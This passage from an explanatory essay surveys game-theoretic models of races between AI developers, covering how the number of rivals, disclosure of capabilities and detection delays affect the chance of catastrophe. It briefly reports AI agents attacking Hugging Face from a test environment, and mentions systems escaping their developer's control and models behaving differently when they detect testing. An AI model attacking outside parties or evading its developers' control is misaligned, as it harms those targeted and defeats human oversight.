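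A tax on chips could therefore make a crowded industry safer but a concentrated one more dangerous. To predict the effect, a regulator would have to estimate the chance of doom and the value of winning, both of which are hard to measure. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that two other policies can help in some circumstances. A government could start a cautious AGI project, which would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. A firm could also make a binding commitment to go slower, which should lead its rivals to slow down too.

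Rivals may not slow down when one lab does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while each holds a stake that it keeps if it loses. When one of *N* evenly matched labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times that stake. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the stake, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller than that, the rivals speed up.

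### Why extra rivals might make everyone more careful

A year before his joint paper, Polborn (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. He begins with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Germany's scientists had similar concerns. If a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, it would do so no matter which country set it off, and a third country's bomb of the same size would not have added to the danger.

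Each player in Polborn's model chooses how loosely to restrict a risky technology. If any player's restrictions are looser than some unknown threshold, the technology causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions give a player a stronger technology and a better chance of winning.

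In this situation, as long as someone else is less careful, a cautious player can loosen its own restrictions and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk. All the players therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, at a level that depends entirely on the player that wants the prize most relative to its fear of catastrophe. Even a developer that values safety highly will loosen its restrictions to match that player's.

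Polborn works through a case in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. Let *N* be the number of players and *π* the value of the prize to the most reckless one, if a catastrophe costs it 1. Let *α* measure how strongly the competition favours the player with the strongest technology. The probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then

*P* = 1 / [1 + (*N*²/(*N* − 1)) × (1 + *π*/*N*)/(*απ*)].

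Fierce competition can lead even players that fear catastrophe to take large risks. With *π* = 0.1, even the most reckless player fears catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win. If *α* is 3, the risk is 6.7 percent with two players and 6.1 percent with three. If *α* is 30, so that a slight advantage nearly decides the contest, two players accept a risk of 42 percent.

More players mean less risk because a small advantage raises a player's chance of winning by less when there are more rivals. The increase is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*² for *N* players, which falls from 1/4 with two players to 4/25 with five. The player's loss from a catastrophe hardly changes, since the catastrophe would kill it regardless of the number of rivals.

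The formula ensures only that no player would gain from a small change in behaviour, so it slightly understates the risk for larger groups. It gives a risk of 4.5 percent for five players when *α* is 3, but at that level a player would gain by becoming 50 percent looser in one step. When no player can gain from a large change either, the risk is about 4.7 percent, which is still lower than for two players.

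Polborn's result has two conditions. First, it applies to the safest equilibrium, which Polborn assumes players will coordinate on. There is always another equilibrium in which every player drops all restrictions, because a player that held back alone would lose ground without making anyone safer. Second, new rivals make the race safer only if they are no more reckless than the most reckless player already in it. If a third player values the prize at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the risk rises from 6.7 to 11.1 percent.

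### Which assumptions decide whether numbers are dangerous

The table compares the chance of catastrophe in three models. The size of the figures depends on invented or illustrative inputs, so only the direction of change within each column is meaningful.

| Number of rivals | Armstrong and colleagues (*μ* = 1, *e* = 1) | Gan (main case) | Polborn (*π* = 0.1, *α* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 6.7% |
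| 3 | 67% | 75% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 4.7% |

One difference is whose carelessness causes the catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it is the winner's, so a team's own shortcut matters only if that team wins. Going from two teams to five therefore cuts the expected loss from a shortcut from *ε*/2 to *ε*/5. In Polborn's model, a player that becomes less careful than the rest increases the risk whether or not it wins, and it bears the full loss however many rivals it has.

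The models also differ in how much a small advantage helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a shortcut of *ε* always raises the chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, whether there are two teams or 20, and extra rivals reduce what a team gives up by taking it. In Polborn's contest, the same shortcut helps less as the number of rivals grows.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also assume that a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms. This assumption fits a country dividing a limited supply of chips among its companies, but it fits less well if each new developer brings its own money and builds its own data centres.

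In Gan's model, every lab keeps its own computing power as others join, and the outcome then depends heavily on where the danger comes from. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. In the main case, the total danger at a given research effort is the same however many labs there are. With more labs, each is responsible for a smaller share of the danger, so each has less reason to slow down. Two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into making AI more capable, three put in 50 percent, and four or five put in 95 percent, the most the model allows.

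Gan also considers labs that each add a fixed amount of danger. A new rival then doesn't reduce the danger that an existing lab is responsible for, and labs may respond to more rivals by doing less research. In Gan's calculations, which covered up to five labs, total risk still rose with each additional lab because more labs were creating danger. So each developer can become more careful while the industry becomes more dangerous.

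The same distinction limits Polborn's conclusion, because he assumes that all the players face a single unknown threshold, so five equally lax players are no more dangerous than one. If accidents were independent, two developers with a 6.7 percent risk each would have about a 13 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, and five with a 4.7 percent risk each would have more than a 20 percent chance. These figures are not predictions, since players would choose different levels of risk if accidents were independent, but they show how easily the effect of adding developers can reverse.

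Real AI development probably involves both kinds of danger. Developers use similar methods, so they might all discover at about the same point that their systems have become uncontrollable. But the attack on Hugging Face came from one company's agents in one company's test environment. When accidents depend on particular developers' mistakes, each new developer adds another chance of an accident, and Polborn's reassuring result doesn't apply.

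The disagreement matters for proposals to merge developers. If every Western developer joined one project and China had one of its own, two rivals would remain. Going from five rivals to two lowers the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but two is the worst number in Polborn's. Reducing enmity or the value of a lead is more likely to help, because it lowers the risk in both models.

### Is it the prize or the shared danger that makes labs race?

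A catastrophe would destroy the gains of every lab, but a lab that speeds up ignores its rivals' losses. Speeding up also improves its chance of taking the commercial prize from them. Gan tries to measure how much each of these two effects adds to the risk. In an example with three labs, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent when they race and 6 percent when they follow the common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The risk falls from 75 percent to 12 percent if the prize no longer depends on speed, and to 33 percent if the labs still compete for the prize but each takes full account of the harm its own research might cause.

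Competition for the prize and a lab's tendency to ignore most of the harm make each other worse, so removing either one helps a great deal. A lab that ignores most of the harm will take large risks even for a modest prize. Gan attributes about 65 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule to competition for the prize, averaging over the order in which the two influences are removed.

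The figure is only an illustration. Gan takes the 75 percent risk at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and makes competition strong enough that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. When Gan lowers that risk to 25 percent, the share attributed to the prize drops to 44 percent.

### What changes when developers can learn and respond

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the models by Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. as static, meaning each side chooses once and cannot respond to a rival's restraint.

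Developers also learn about a system's dangers over time. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release a possibly unsafe system now or test it first and decide later. A firm that releases early finds out whether its system is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't. Because the firms' technologies are similar, each also learns from the other's release.

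Competition can lead to two opposite mistakes in this model. If being first brings a large advantage, both firms may release too early, sometimes only because each expects the other to. But if testing gives unreliable results, each may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's release. Fewer firms then release early than would maximise their joint profit. A rival can therefore give a firm a reason to wait when the technology is moderately risky.

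This depends on the developer being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does lasting damage. That is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that has escaped its developer's control. Also, waiting is a mistake only from the firms' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would do great harm to society, the best outcome for society is usually that neither firm releases early.

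Safety work can also improve the product, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can change the outcome of a race. A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this could matter. Their score, *c* − *s*, assumes that each unit of safety reduces progress by a full unit. The reduction may be only *k* units, because some safety work also makes the system more reliable and easier to sell. The score then becomes *c* − *ks*, and the equilibrium safety level becomes *μ*/(*ken*), up to the same maximum of 1. If *k* is one half, the two fierce rivals who faced a 50 percent chance of disaster choose total safety. If *k* is zero or negative, safety doesn't lower their score, so they have no reason to cut it, however strong their enmity or competition.

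The value of *k* probably varies between precautions. Customers notice when a model follows instructions reliably or resists hackers, so a developer can recover some of the cost of that work. They are much less likely to notice a month spent checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Competitive pressure should do the most harm to precautions that slow a developer down without visibly changing its product.

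## Is a race safer when rivals know each other's progress?

Secrecy can make a race more dangerous, because a developer that overestimates its rivals may take risks to catch up with competitors that are actually behind it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

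In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity (*e*) of 1 and a maximum capability (*μ*) of 2, teams without this knowledge choose total safety, and the chance of disaster is zero. That chance rises to 33 percent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 percent if each also knows its rival's.

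### When each team knows only its own capability

Suppose a team learns its own capability, *x*, before it chooses how careful to be. Armstrong and colleagues show that in equilibrium its safety level is

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this comes to *x*/2. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with a capability of 1.8 chooses 0.9.

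Weak teams take bigger risks because they have less to lose. A shortcut adds to the danger only if the team that takes it wins. The team with a capability of 0.4 wins 20 percent of its races, compared with 90 percent for the team with a capability of 1.8, so the stronger team risks far more by taking the same shortcut.

Even the strong team cuts safety slightly, because the weak teams' shortcuts narrow its lead. Capabilities range from 0 to 2, but scores, which are capability minus safety level, range only from 0 to 1. Because the scores are closer together, a small shortcut raises a team's chance of winning by twice as much as it would if every team were equally careful.

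If *μ* were 4 instead of 2, any team with a capability above 2 would choose total safety, and only teams in the lower half of the capability range would take risks. The more capable team always wins in this version of the model, so a disaster could happen only if both teams were in that lower half. The overall risk of disaster would be 8 percent.

### When every team knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team still wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second team. If the lead is Δ, the leader chooses

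*s* = Δ/*e*,

again up to a maximum of 1. The leader is as careful as it can be without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, so the formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.6. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, and its expected payoff from winning would be 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the second team would expect 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.35 from losing, so it would cut corners to win.

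Learning about a rival can therefore make a leader either more careful or less. In a race where *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1, a leader with a capability of 1.2 accepts a 40 percent risk of disaster if it knows only its own capability. If both teams know that the rival's capability is 1.0, the lead is only 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80 percent. If they know that the rival's capability is 0.2, the lead is 1 and the risk falls to zero. Across all possible pairs of teams, the added risk in close races outweighs the reduced risk in lopsided ones, so the average risk is 42 percent when teams know each other's capability, compared with 33 percent when they know only their own.

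### When public information is safer than private

The order can reverse. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to four races between two teams.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

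Between the fiercest rivals (*e* = 1), public information is never safer than private information, and it compares worse as capability matters more (higher *μ*). Raising *μ* from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter when capabilities are private, but only to a little over half when they are public. The risk falls faster with private information because a very risky race then happens only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that is inversely proportional to the square of *μ*. When information is public, the two teams only have to be close in capability, which has a chance roughly inversely proportional to *μ* itself.

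In the last row, where enmity is lower, public information is safer. A less hostile second team gives up more readily, so a leader that can see it has a lead of 0.5 can choose total safety. A leader that knows only its own capability can't tell whether its lead is that large. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer under the formulas until *μ* reaches about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it secret when enmity is high or capability matters a lot.

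### How much does a small lead decide?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption in a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

Here *m* is decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead matters. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 88 percent if *m* is 20. If *m* is zero, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

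Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three scenarios, in which states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. They too find that states are safer knowing neither than knowing only their own. But they find that making capabilities public has two opposing effects. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, but they cut safety sharply if they discover they are close, because doing so could decide who wins.

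Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. With a *μ* of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. As small leads matter less, states that can see each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, because they know how little a shortcut would gain them. A state that knows only its own capability never learns that its rival has no real chance of winning, so it gives up shortcuts more slowly.

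Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness therefore applies only to bitter rivals in a decisive race. Even then, openness can make little difference to the risk. For this same pair of values, their formulas for a perfectly decisive race give a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. An earlier draft of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), suggests that *m* depends on how developers make progress. If they can reach very powerful AI by adding computing power to known methods, whoever is slightly ahead will probably stay ahead, and *m* is high. If they still need to find the right algorithm among many candidates, luck matters more and *m* is low. It would also be low if latecomers catch up as easily as Arbel and Tokson argue.

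Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser's system, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. If enmity is 1, neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, and both contribute equally to the danger, safety falls by up to half. The race also becomes more dangerous in the other two scenarios, so neither secrecy nor openness solves this problem.

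### Do historical races fit the theory?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with weapons and space programmes. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

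The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, had the opposite effect. It showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, sped it up, and the first American satellite launched four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to do the same.

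These cases were chosen to fit the theory, so they cannot test it. The missile and satellite cases also show governments speeding up, which is not the same as skipping precautions. The missile race began with a boast that other countries couldn't check, so it is better evidence about false claims than about secrecy.

Whether a large gap makes a race safer may also depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, finds that a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous if the rivals are very hostile. People may also give up less readily than the theory predicts. In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development.

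### Capability, safety practice and compliance

People who call for transparency often don't specify what developers should reveal. A developer could disclose its capability (what its systems can do), its safety practice (such as the tests it ran and the faults it found), or its compliance with a particular rule or promise (such as a pause in training).

The models in Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. cover only the disclosure of capability. Players infer how careful a rival will be from its incentives, but they never observe its precautions. The finding that public information can be dangerous is therefore not an argument against publishing safety tests.

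*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models one effect of exposing teams' safety practices. Teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, and skipping precautions makes a team faster. But if customers discover that a team has been careless, they stop buying its products. Suppose a careless team works twice as fast as a careful rival. If it isn't discovered, it gets two thirds of the market, compared with half if it had been careful too. If the chance of discovery is above 25 percent, its expected share falls below half. This calculation leaves out the cost of the precautions and assumes that customers can recognise poor safety work and care about it.

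The closest model of compliance is Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, in which two firms race until they decide to stop, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long, both may race forever, because a firm that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival responded. If the delay is short enough, both eventually stop. But when each firm has only moderate trust in the other, faster detection can backfire, because each loses less by waiting and so may keep racing until it sees the other stop. Even faster detection can restore cooperation, because a firm that stops first can then expect a quick response. Unreleased models are a further obstacle, since Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities.

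### Publishing a score before release

Suppose a developer publishes its new model's score on a capability test a month before releasing the model. A rival that is far behind learns that dropping a few safety tests won't be enough to catch up, while one that is only weeks behind learns that it might be. If small leads are valuable, the score is more likely to encourage shortcuts than to prevent them, because the leading American developers are so close together. The harm would probably be modest, since rivals can test the model themselves once it is released, and the early score gives them only an extra month to react.

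This disclosure doesn't exactly match the public-information scenario, because it reveals only one developer's capability, whereas in the models both sides learn both capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat what each side knows as fixed, although real developers choose what to publish. Emery and colleagues note that demonstrating a capability helps competitors but also brings prestige and funding. A developer therefore has a reason to publish flattering scores and withhold the others. If outsiders can't check a score, an exaggerated one could provoke rivals, as Khrushchev's boast did.

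Publishing a model's safety results alongside its score would give rivals some evidence that the developer was taking care. If the race is an assurance game, that could persuade them to be careful too. But safety disclosures might also help a rival overtake the developer. For example, a developer that announces two more months of testing shows its rivals how much time they have to get ahead.

Another option is to limit who receives information about developers' progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that mandatory transparency could be valuable even if only government officials received the information. Officials could then check whether a developer's precautions matched its model's capability without revealing to a close rival how little it needed to catch up. However, developers that overestimated their rivals' progress would continue to do so.

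The case for publishing progress is stronger once developers have agreed to limits. If they adopted OpenAI's proposed perplexity thresholds, for instance, a developer's perplexity score would show whether it had reached a level that required new safeguards, so the score would be evidence of compliance as well as capability. A close rival might still be tempted to overtake, but it could also see whether the others were keeping to the limits. Someone other than the developer would have to verify the score, and between rival states this could mean admitting foreign inspectors.

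## When can rivals slow down together without being forced to?

Rivals can slow down voluntarily if each would rather hold back than race when it expects the others to hold back. Some company heads say this describes them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard when both men say they want it.

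Trust would be enough for AI companies to slow down together in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, so whether they can do it without being forced to depends first on which game they are playing.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) lay out and reject the argument that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. People who want their country to race believe that this technology would give whoever controlled it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. On this view, each side gets 3 points if neither races, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. Racing earns a side one point more than restraint if its rival holds back and two points more if its rival races, so both sides race.

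Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this table sets the payoffs for racing too high. Racing leaves less time for safety research, and it might provoke a rival that fears domination into starting a war. The winner might also lose control of its own AI and so fail to gain dominance. They therefore reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.

The revised table only just supports restraint, because a side whose rival holds back gets 3 points whether it races or not, and a side whose rival races still does better by racing. For this to be an assurance game, mutual restraint has to be worth slightly more than racing while the rival holds back. It might be, because rivals that cooperate could also do safety research together, which is one of the benefits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect from cooperation.

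A short calculation shows which beliefs matter. Suppose that winning the race is worth *W*, losing it costs *L*, and a catastrophe costs each side *C*. Racing causes a catastrophe with probability *q*, whether one side races or both do, and mutual restraint is worth zero. A side that races against a restrained rival then expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qC*, so it prefers to hold back if

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *C*).

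If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the chance of catastrophe must exceed 50 percent before restraint makes sense. The threshold falls to 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is an assurance game, in which each side does better by holding back if its rival does too. Against a racing rival, a side still does better by racing unless catastrophe is certain, because holding back gives up its chance of winning without removing the danger.

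The cost of losing, *L*, doesn't appear in the formula, so fear of a rival's victory can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does mean that each side needs more trust in the other before it holds back. When *W* is 1, *C* is 9, *q* is 20 percent and *L* is 1, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If *L* is 4, the figure rises to 67 percent.

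*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that racing is the only equilibrium even when everyone takes the risk of catastrophe into account. It says companies and states see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss and catastrophe as only a future possibility, so cautious ones race to avoid the certain loss. But falling behind is certain only if the rival keeps going. The argument explains why a side that expects its rival to race will race too, which is equally true in an assurance game, where each side prefers to slow down if the other does.

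In a third case, which game theorists call Deadlock, both sides would rather race together than hold back together. In the laboratory race designed by Fernández Domingos and Han, two players who are always safe can each expect 59 points, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. When the maximum risk of a setback is 10 percent, being unsafe together earns each player about 61 points, so they have no reason to want an agreement. They do have a reason when the maximum risk is 60 percent, because being unsafe together then earns each of them only about 27 points.

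The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and the other at 20, the first may race no matter what the second does, and the second would then be slowing down alone. Governments face the same calculation, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### A race in which firms can respond

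These tables treat the race as a single choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so two units of time at full speed add two units of capability.

Safety, which includes both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, a firm at full speed moves twice as fast as safety. The more capable firm sets the frontier. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the frontier is above safety, and the disaster rate stays the same or rises as the gap widens. If the firms pause while the frontier is above safety, the danger continues until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

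Until then, a firm with capability *A*₁ and a rival with capability *A*₂ earns profits at a rate of

exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂).

Here *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* how much it loses from its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together. Each firm tries to maximise its future profits, discounted at a rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, when the firms are level with each other and with safety, they advance at speed *g*, so they are never in danger. If one firm is ahead, the other goes at full speed, and the leader may slow down to let it catch up.

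### Three levels of danger

Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are three possible outcomes, depending on the effective hazard, *λ*. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety line exactly as valuable as it is under the actual danger, which may grow over time.

- If *λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two firms that start level on the safety line pacing forever.
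- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In an equilibrium here, each firm follows a rule that depends only on the two firms' current capabilities and the level of safety, and neither firm could gain at any point by changing its own rule.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the danger cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Profits grow at a rate of *α* − *β* = 1 if both firms race and at half that rate if both pace, so racing together adds 0.5 to growth. That isn't worth it if the danger is above 0.5. If a firm that is slightly ahead and on the safety line paces while its rival races, its profits grow at a rate of *gα* − *β* = 0. Racing would add 1, so the firm slows down alone only if the danger is above 1.

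The table shows the growth rate of a firm's profits minus the rate of disaster, assuming the danger is the same at any distance above the safety line.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Firm races, rival paces | Firm paces while ahead, rival races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Either |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Pacing |

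If the firms could choose only once, the middle row would be a prisoner's dilemma. A firm would get 0.6 by racing while its rival paced and only 0.5 if both paced, yet both firms would prefer pacing together to racing together. Pacing becomes possible because a rival can respond to what a firm does. So the dispute over which game fits AI is partly about whether developers can see and respond to each other's moves.

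The first row is a Deadlock. The firms prefer to race even though an effective hazard of 0.3 means a 26 percent chance of disaster in each time unit and makes disaster certain if they race for long enough. The public might well want them to stop, but they won't stop voluntarily. The cutoffs are this high only because profits in the example grow so quickly. If *α* and *β* were a tenth as large, the cutoffs would be 0.05 and 0.1.

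The range in which both outcomes are possible is (1 − *g*)*β* wide. If a rival's progress hardly affects a firm's profits, the range almost disappears, and the firm can decide what to do without guessing what its rival will do. The more each firm's progress hurts the other, the more the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

### Why slowing down alone may not pay

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. One firm is on the safety line and its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader considers slowing to the speed of safety, which would let its rival catch up in 0.2 time units.

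If the leader expects the rival to keep racing after drawing level, the leader would have to resume racing too, having given up its lead for a short period of safety. That plan is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so the leader races. If the leader expects the rival to pace after drawing level, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370, so the leader slows down, even though the technology and the danger are the same in both cases.

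The possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain, so on these figures the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that its rival will pace. The threshold is this low partly because the lead is so small. With a lead of more than about 0.29, slowing down immediately would be worth less than racing even if the rival were certain to pace afterwards. Close races are the most dangerous kind in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, but in this model the leader gives up less by slowing down when the race is close.

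Firms also need to be close to the safety line. If safety is far behind, pausing until it catches up means a long wait with no growth, while existing systems remain dangerous. With a constant danger of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about an eighth of a time unit. A truce is therefore easier to start before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

### The threat that sustains pacing

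Firms can also base their decisions on what has already happened. Under the simplest such rule, a grim trigger, both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the danger never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to racing together.

The threat is believable because racing is an equilibrium in this range. A firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too, so it has no reason to back down from the punishment. Below the lower cutoff, the threat is useless because both firms would rather race anyway. Above the upper cutoff, a firm on the safety line loses by racing while its rival paces, so the firms can keep pacing without a threat.

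Cooperation between firms isn't always safe, however. Fudenberg and Koh find that patient firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each firm tolerates its rival's turn because its own will follow. These firms cooperate to increase their profits, and they may accept some extra danger to do so.

Faster safety research favours pacing because firms then give up less growth to stay on the safety line. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant danger of 0.3, pacing then becomes possible, whereas before only racing was. But if the danger starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the line, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as a firm can.

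Patience helps rivals slow down together if the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, riskier years. If the danger is constant, patience doesn't change which patterns are equilibria.

Greater danger also favours pacing, so a precaution that reduces the danger can lead firms to race. For example, if a new precaution cuts the danger above the safety line from 1.2 to 0.3 without moving the line, firms that would have paced and avoided disaster race instead, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually. A precaution that speeds up safety progress doesn't have this drawback.

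### How soon must a rival find out?

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice a breach for months. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay by assuming that a model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed gains a lead of 1 − *g* for each time unit it goes unnoticed. Its rival can start racing too once it notices, but can't remove the lead.

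The delay in detecting a breach matters only between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last whatever the delay, because racing in secret has no net benefit. Between them, when the danger always stays below (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last only if the delay is no longer than a certain maximum. With the same values as before and a constant danger, that maximum is about 0.09 time units if the danger is 0.6, and about 0.61 if it is 0.9. If a time unit were a year, these would be roughly one month and seven months. The parameters are invented, but they illustrate a useful pattern, which is that rivals must be able to detect a breach sooner when the technology is less dangerous.

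Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could report on a developer's internal progress before release, so that rivals learn of it sooner. A firm would then have less reason to cheat, because its rival would soon know and respond. By contrast, teams never respond to each other's choices in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where transparency can backfire.

They are too optimistic about internal models in one respect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment, so a model can be dangerous before its developer deploys it. If danger starts earlier, developers would gain less from racing in secret, but everyone would also face a risk that rivals couldn't see.

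Gan examines a more extreme form of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research brings the danger closer for all of them, so labs choose the same slow pace they would under a common rule. In the three-lab example, the labs put about 0.06 percent of their computing power into making AI more capable, compared with 50 percent when they race. In practice, publication would slow labs less, since they would delay releases and keep some research private. Foreign rivals would also benefit from whatever they published.

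### When a firm cannot restart

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that has paused can return to full speed immediately, so it risks little by slowing down. In the example above, the leader that wrongly trusted its rival lost only about 1.5 percent of the value of racing. The pauses of 2026 were also meant to be temporary.

*Racing to Ruin* covers the opposite case, in which a firm that stops can't restart, perhaps because it has lost its research teams or computing infrastructure. Fudenberg and Koh show that this can lead to a war of attrition, in which both firms want the race to end but neither wants to stop first. In one of their examples, a firm's payoff is 10 if both stop together, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops but its rival never does. Wrongly trusting a rival to stop therefore leaves a firm with 37 percent less than it would get by racing forever.

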